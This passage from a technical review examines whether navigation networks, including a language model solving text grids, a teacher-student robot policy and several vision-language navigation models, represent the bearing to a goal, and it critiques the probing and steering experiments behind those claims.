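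The planning process described above doesn't seem to require the network to represent the direction to a target in advance, because chains extend from both boxes and targets until they meet. The network could still use that direction to choose which box to move first or which of several chains to strengthen, and the pooling step could carry that information across the board.

A linear probe with access to every square could recover the displacement from the box to the target by counting the push directions stored there, even if the network never computed it. An experiment that probes for the displacement would have to rule this out. In the example with the opening at y = 3, the route has three pushes right, two up and two down. Subtracting "left" from "right" and "down" from "up" gives (3, 0), which is the displacement. The version with the opening at y = 2 gives the same result.

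Researchers could avoid this by walling off the target completely, so that it still has a bearing but no complete route leads to it. They would also have to check that the readout doesn't grow with distance, since the network marks target positions in separate channels. If a bearing code passed both checks, they could change its direction at the first tick, without touching the path channels, and see whether the arrows grew differently.

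## Language-model agents and robot navigation policies

Nearly all the navigators discussed so far learned about space only by training on navigation or on records of navigation. Language-model agents and many recent robot policies start from networks trained on text and pictures, so they may have features for words such as "left" before they start navigating. This makes it harder to tell whether a feature represents the goal's direction, a word in the instructions or the next action.

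### A map inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigates grids with 7 to 15 squares on a side. At each step, the model receives the whole grid as text, writes some reasoning, and chooses "up", "down", "left" or "right".

The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning. They trained probes that take these activations and the coordinates of one square, and label that square as agent, goal, wall, open or padding (which fills smaller grids out to full size). Applying the probes to every square produces a decoded map.

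A non-linear probe labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly, but a linear probe labelled only 39.1 per cent correctly. The paper's text implies that the 39.1 per cent figure is for 11-by-11 grids, but the study's poster gives that figure for 15-by-15 grids and 31.6 per cent for 11-by-11 grids. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

That may be true, but this comparison can't show it, because the linear probe could not have located the goal however the model stored it. For a square at (x, y), the probe's score for a label such as "goal" is

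score(label) = w · h + u·x + v·y + b

where each label has its own weights w, u and v and constant b. Suppose the goal is at (5, 5), with open squares at (4, 5) and (6, 5). To label all three correctly, the score for "goal" minus the score for "open" must be positive at x = 5 and negative at x = 4 and x = 6. But h is the same for all three squares, so the difference changes by the same amount with each step east. It can't rise and then fall.

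This linear probe would fail even if the network stored the goal's coordinates as two separate activations, because finding the goal requires comparing x with the stored coordinate x_g. One way to compare them is (x − x_g)², which contains the product of x and x_g. The non-linear probe can approximate that product. A fairer test would use linear probes to predict the goal's coordinates directly, as Lan and colleagues did, or train a separate linear probe for each location, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did for maze walls.

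### Why two locations don't show a bearing

The non-linear probe located the agent and goal only roughly. On 7-by-7 grids, its top prediction for each was exactly right about 80 per cent of the time. On 15-by-15 grids, this fell to 40 per cent for the agent and 20 per cent for the goal, although the average error stayed below two squares (horizontal plus vertical distance).

Errors of this size can noticeably change the bearing to the goal. If the errors in the two locations add up to two squares sideways, the bearing is off by 27° when the goal is four squares away and by 11° when it is ten away.

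As with Lan and colleagues' agents, reading accurate locations from the activations wouldn't show that the model computes a bearing. The prompt already numbers the rows and columns and marks the agent and goal with their own symbols, so the activations may hold little more than two copied positions.

The study tested one quantity that depends on both the agent's location and the goal's, the length of the shortest path between them. A linear probe on activations from before reasoning predicted this length with an average error of 3.4 steps and an R² of 0.42. This is some evidence that the activations relate the agent's location to the goal's. However, path length doesn't indicate which way to go, and recovering the grid's size might account for part of the score, since larger grids tend to have longer paths.

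The model's behaviour is consistent with following a bearing to the goal. All its moves were optimal in grids without obstacles, compared with 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. But routes through mazes are also longer and more complicated, so a model that planned its route would probably do worse in them too.

### What changes after reasoning

The researchers repeated their measurements after the model had written its reasoning, just before it gave its move.

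| What the non-linear decoders recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares labelled correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Agent squares identified | 85% | 55% |
| Goal squares identified | 83% | 56% |
| Next action | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The figures for agent and goal squares look better than they are, because the probe also gave these labels to many neighbouring squares. Only 15 per cent of its "goal" labels were correct before reasoning, and only 4 per cent after.

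As the model settles on a move, its activations at these points contain less readable information about the map and more about the next action. A bearing probe fitted after reasoning would therefore be especially likely to detect the chosen move. The model could also write in its reasoning that the goal is, for example, below and to the right, and then use those words to choose a move. The bearing would then be an intermediate quantity written in the text, and a probe at the end of the prompt could miss it.

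Preliminary editing experiments did not show which information the model uses. The researchers used pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and therefore in the correct move. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 runs. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only when the activations were copied at the grid symbols or at the symbol just before the answer.

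The successful edits are too broad to show that the model encodes a bearing. Replacing the grid's activations at every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing everything just before the answer largely copies over the other run's decision. The failed edits aren't strong evidence against a bearing code either. The researchers tested only three of the model's layers individually, and other parts of the network may have kept the original information. When edits were made after the model had reasoned, the text it had written may already have fixed the answer, since the researchers report that the chosen action's probability is close to 1 by then.

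### A robot that steers without readable goal coordinates

Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) report in *LCLA* that a robot policy can find its target even though linear probes fail to recover the target's position from one of its hidden layers. They trained a teacher network that receives exact measurements from a simulator and a student network that receives a camera image and an instruction such as "Navigate to the chair".

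The teacher learned by reward to control the speeds of a robot's two wheels. Its input consists of 159 numbers, of which 150 describe obstacles. The other nine begin with

g_x, g_y, sin β, cos β

where (g_x, g_y) is the goal's position relative to the robot and β is its egocentric bearing. The rest describe the robot's own motion. The teacher thus receives both the displacement and the bearing.

The student learned to reproduce the 256 activations of the teacher's second hidden layer from a picture and an instruction. A frozen vision-language network processes both inputs, and a smaller trainable network converts its output into 256 numbers. The teacher's remaining layers, also frozen, convert those numbers into wheel speeds. The student reached its target in 90.4 per cent of episodes in the training room, compared with 97.7 per cent for the teacher. It succeeded in 80.5 per cent of episodes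 in an unfamiliar simulated room and 70.7 per cent of trials on a real robot.

Subedi and colleagues then trained linear probes on the 256 activations of each network. The teacher's probes recovered the goal's coordinates with an R² of 1.000 and its bearing with an average error of 0.03°. For the student, the R² for the goal's coordinates and distance was close to zero.

As with PointGoal agents, the teacher's result is weak evidence of what the teacher learned to compute, because the bearing had entered the network only two layers earlier. The student's result is more informative because the student has to work from images.

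When Subedi and colleagues passed both sets of activations through the teacher's final layers, the two networks steered in the same direction in 84.3 per cent of held-out states. They suggest that the student preserves the information needed for control without reconstructing the teacher's geometry.

This could work partly because the final layers tolerate large errors. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the teacher's activations, the teacher still succeeded every time, and at a standard deviation of 3 it succeeded 75.5 per cent of the time. They don't report how large the activations normally are, so it is hard to say how severe this noise is. Still, the student probably needs to match only those combinations of activations that affect the wheels. Its training also directly penalized differences between its wheel speeds and the teacher's.

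The 84.3 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the paper doesn't report how often the teacher turned each way. If the teacher turned left in 80 per cent of the test states, a student that always turned left would agree with it 80 per cent of the time. The two networks' wheel speeds correlate at 0.56 for the left wheel and 0.60 for the right, so the student did more than repeat one command. But a linear fit from the student's speeds would explain only about a third of the variance in the teacher's.

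The near-zero R² is also surprisingly low. Suppose the student had a linear signal only for whether the goal was to the left or right, and this signal was correct 84.3 per cent of the time. If goals were spread evenly between 30° to the left and 30° to the right, a linear probe for the bearing would have an R² of about 0.35.

Some of the steering agreement may come from avoiding obstacles, which doesn't require the goal's position. The student may also store the goal's side non-linearly, or the probes may have overfitted. The probes' 53,556 states came from only 215 episodes, and states within an episode tend to be similar. With 256 weights per readout, a weak but real signal might not carry over to new episodes. A non-linear probe and a linear probe for "left" or "right" would help separate these explanations.

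The student could also compute a bearing in an earlier layer and convert it into a steering command before the layer the researchers tested. This is plausible because the target is visible and each training episode starts with the robot facing within about 29° of it, so the target's horizontal position in the image is almost equivalent to its egocentric bearing.

The result is reasonable evidence that a policy can steer without a linearly readable goal position at the point where its controller takes over. The student could still represent the goal's bearing elsewhere. Subedi and colleagues don't report an angular error for the student, but the near-zero scores for both coordinates make a good linear code for bearing unlikely at that layer.

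### Steering "left", "forward" and reasoning

Vision-language navigation models use camera images to follow written directions, such as "go down the hall and stop by the window". Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts from the original language model could still influence such policies after navigation training, in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*.

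DualVLN is a navigation model built on Qwen2.5-VL, which was trained on text and images. Its language component outputs arrow symbols instead of words like "left", and a separate network produces the robot's motion. In each layer of the language component, certain units add fixed vectors to the activations. Researchers worked out which words each vector promotes most and found that the units promoting direction words were still present after navigation training.

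They then fixed the units for one concept at 10 and those for an opposing concept at −10 while the model navigated. The table shows how this changed the frequency of each motion over five episodes.

| Robot's motion | With "left" raised and "right" lowered | With "forward" raised and "turn" lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | +7.8% | −19.3% |
| Turning right | −3.0% | −0.8% |
| Moving forward | +0.8% | +3.2% |

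The changes are in the expected directions, but most are small, and the sample is only five episodes. Makowski and colleagues don't report what happens when they fix the same number of unrelated units, so some of the effect could come from general disruption.

The researchers edited units that represent words for motion and did not test whether the model represents where its goal is. An edit to "left" could make the robot turn left wherever its goal is. Researchers could distinguish this from an edit to the egocentric goal bearing by using the wall test described earlier, applying the edit while a wall blocks the robot's left side.

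The researchers were much more successful at changing whether a model reasons before it acts. AwareVLN, another navigation model, either writes out its reasoning first or gives an action directly. It reasoned in 12 per cent of calls with its usual camera but only 3 per cent with a lower fisheye camera. The researchers subtracted the average activations for direct actions from those for reasoning, then added multiples of this difference to the activations at one layer as the model produced its first output token.

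With the fisheye camera, adding the difference vector raised the reasoning rate to 55 per cent, and adding four times that vector raised it to 100 per cent. Random vectors never raised it above 3 per cent. This is good evidence that the difference vector controls the choice between reasoning and acting directly.

The researchers also tried this on a real robot, switching on the steering vector when an operator judged that the robot had failed, for instance because it was stuck in a loop. The success rate rose from 37.2 to 74.4 per cent, and the robot recovered from 59.3 per cent of its failures. These percentages fit 43 trials, with 16 initial successes and 16 recoveries. The researchers didn't compare this with letting the robot continue after a failure or giving it a random vector, so some of the recoveries might have happened anyway. The vector also doesn't specify a direction, so it may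 have helped the robot choose a route without changing any representation of where the goal was.

### Training a policy to output a bearing

*AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that outputs direction explicitly. The policy adapts a two-billion-parameter vision-language model to follow written instructions through simulated buildings. At each decision, it receives the instruction, the current image and eight earlier images. It predicts the position of the next route point in the image, the probability that the route is visible, the probability that it should stop, and the bearing of the route relative to the agent. A fixed program converts these predictions into movements.

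The bearing label is much closer to a route direction than to a goal bearing, because it comes from the reference route, which follows the instruction. Where possible, the software picks a visible point up to 6 metres ahead along a nearly straight stretch of that route. Otherwise, it picks the next route point. It then calculates the angle from the robot to the chosen point. For example, if the route leaves through a door behind the robot while the destination lies straight ahead beyond a wall, the correct output is "behind".

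An explicit bearing is useful because a point in the camera image can't represent a route outside the camera's view. In 54.5 per cent of the 1,839 test episodes, the first step of the route was more than 90° from the robot's initial heading, while the camera covered only 45° on either side.

Karim and colleagues compared several ways of converting the same network's outputs into movement. An episode counted as a success if the robot stopped within 3 metres of its destination.

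| How the robot chooses its direction | Success, early version | Success, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted route bearing | 39.4% | 53.6% |
| Point in the picture, or a 90° turn if the route is out of view | Not reported | 39.7% |
| Point in the picture, or a displacement output if the route is out of view | 22.7% | 28.2% |

The displacement output had a weight of zero in the training objective, so the network was not directly trained to make it correct. The gap between 39.4 and 22.7 per cent is therefore not evidence that a bearing is a better format than a displacement. On starts more than 90° away from the route, the final version's first turn brought the robot within 90° of the route in 7.6 per cent of cases when it used the displacement and 69.0 per cent when it used the bearing.

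The comparison with the 90° turn is fairer, because the network had learned to predict the point in the picture. The bearing's advantage in that comparison was 13.9 percentage points. Some of the later training had used the bearing to choose movements, which might have favoured it, but the advantage was still 11.4 points in a version without that training. Both figures measure how useful the bearing is to the program that moves the robot, not whether the network would have represented a bearing without being trained to.

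A linear probe could probably recover the route bearing from this policy's final layers, but that would be unsurprising. The network was trained directly to predict the bearing, and this training also changed the layers below the output. The taxi transformer is more informative because its training never included the bearing as a target.

The predicted bearing is also very close to an action, so it doesn't count as an intermediate quantity. The network chooses among 24 directions spaced 15° apart, and the robot turns in 15° steps. If the route is out of view at 45° to the left, the program makes three left turns.

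The bearing may partly reflect direction words in the instruction. When Karim and colleagues swapped "left" and "right" in the first clause of 389 instructions, the early version reversed its first turn in 44 per cent of cases, although the building stayed the same. A probe for "left" in such a network could be detecting a word in the instruction instead of a direction inferred from the pictures.

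To test whether a bearing emerges without direct training, researchers could train the same network without the bearing output and probe its middle layers when the route is out of view. They would need to control for direction words in the instruction, in addition to the usual controls for route direction and next action. They would also have to test late enough in an episode for the network to have seen the destination, since the instruction doesn't give the destination's coordinates.
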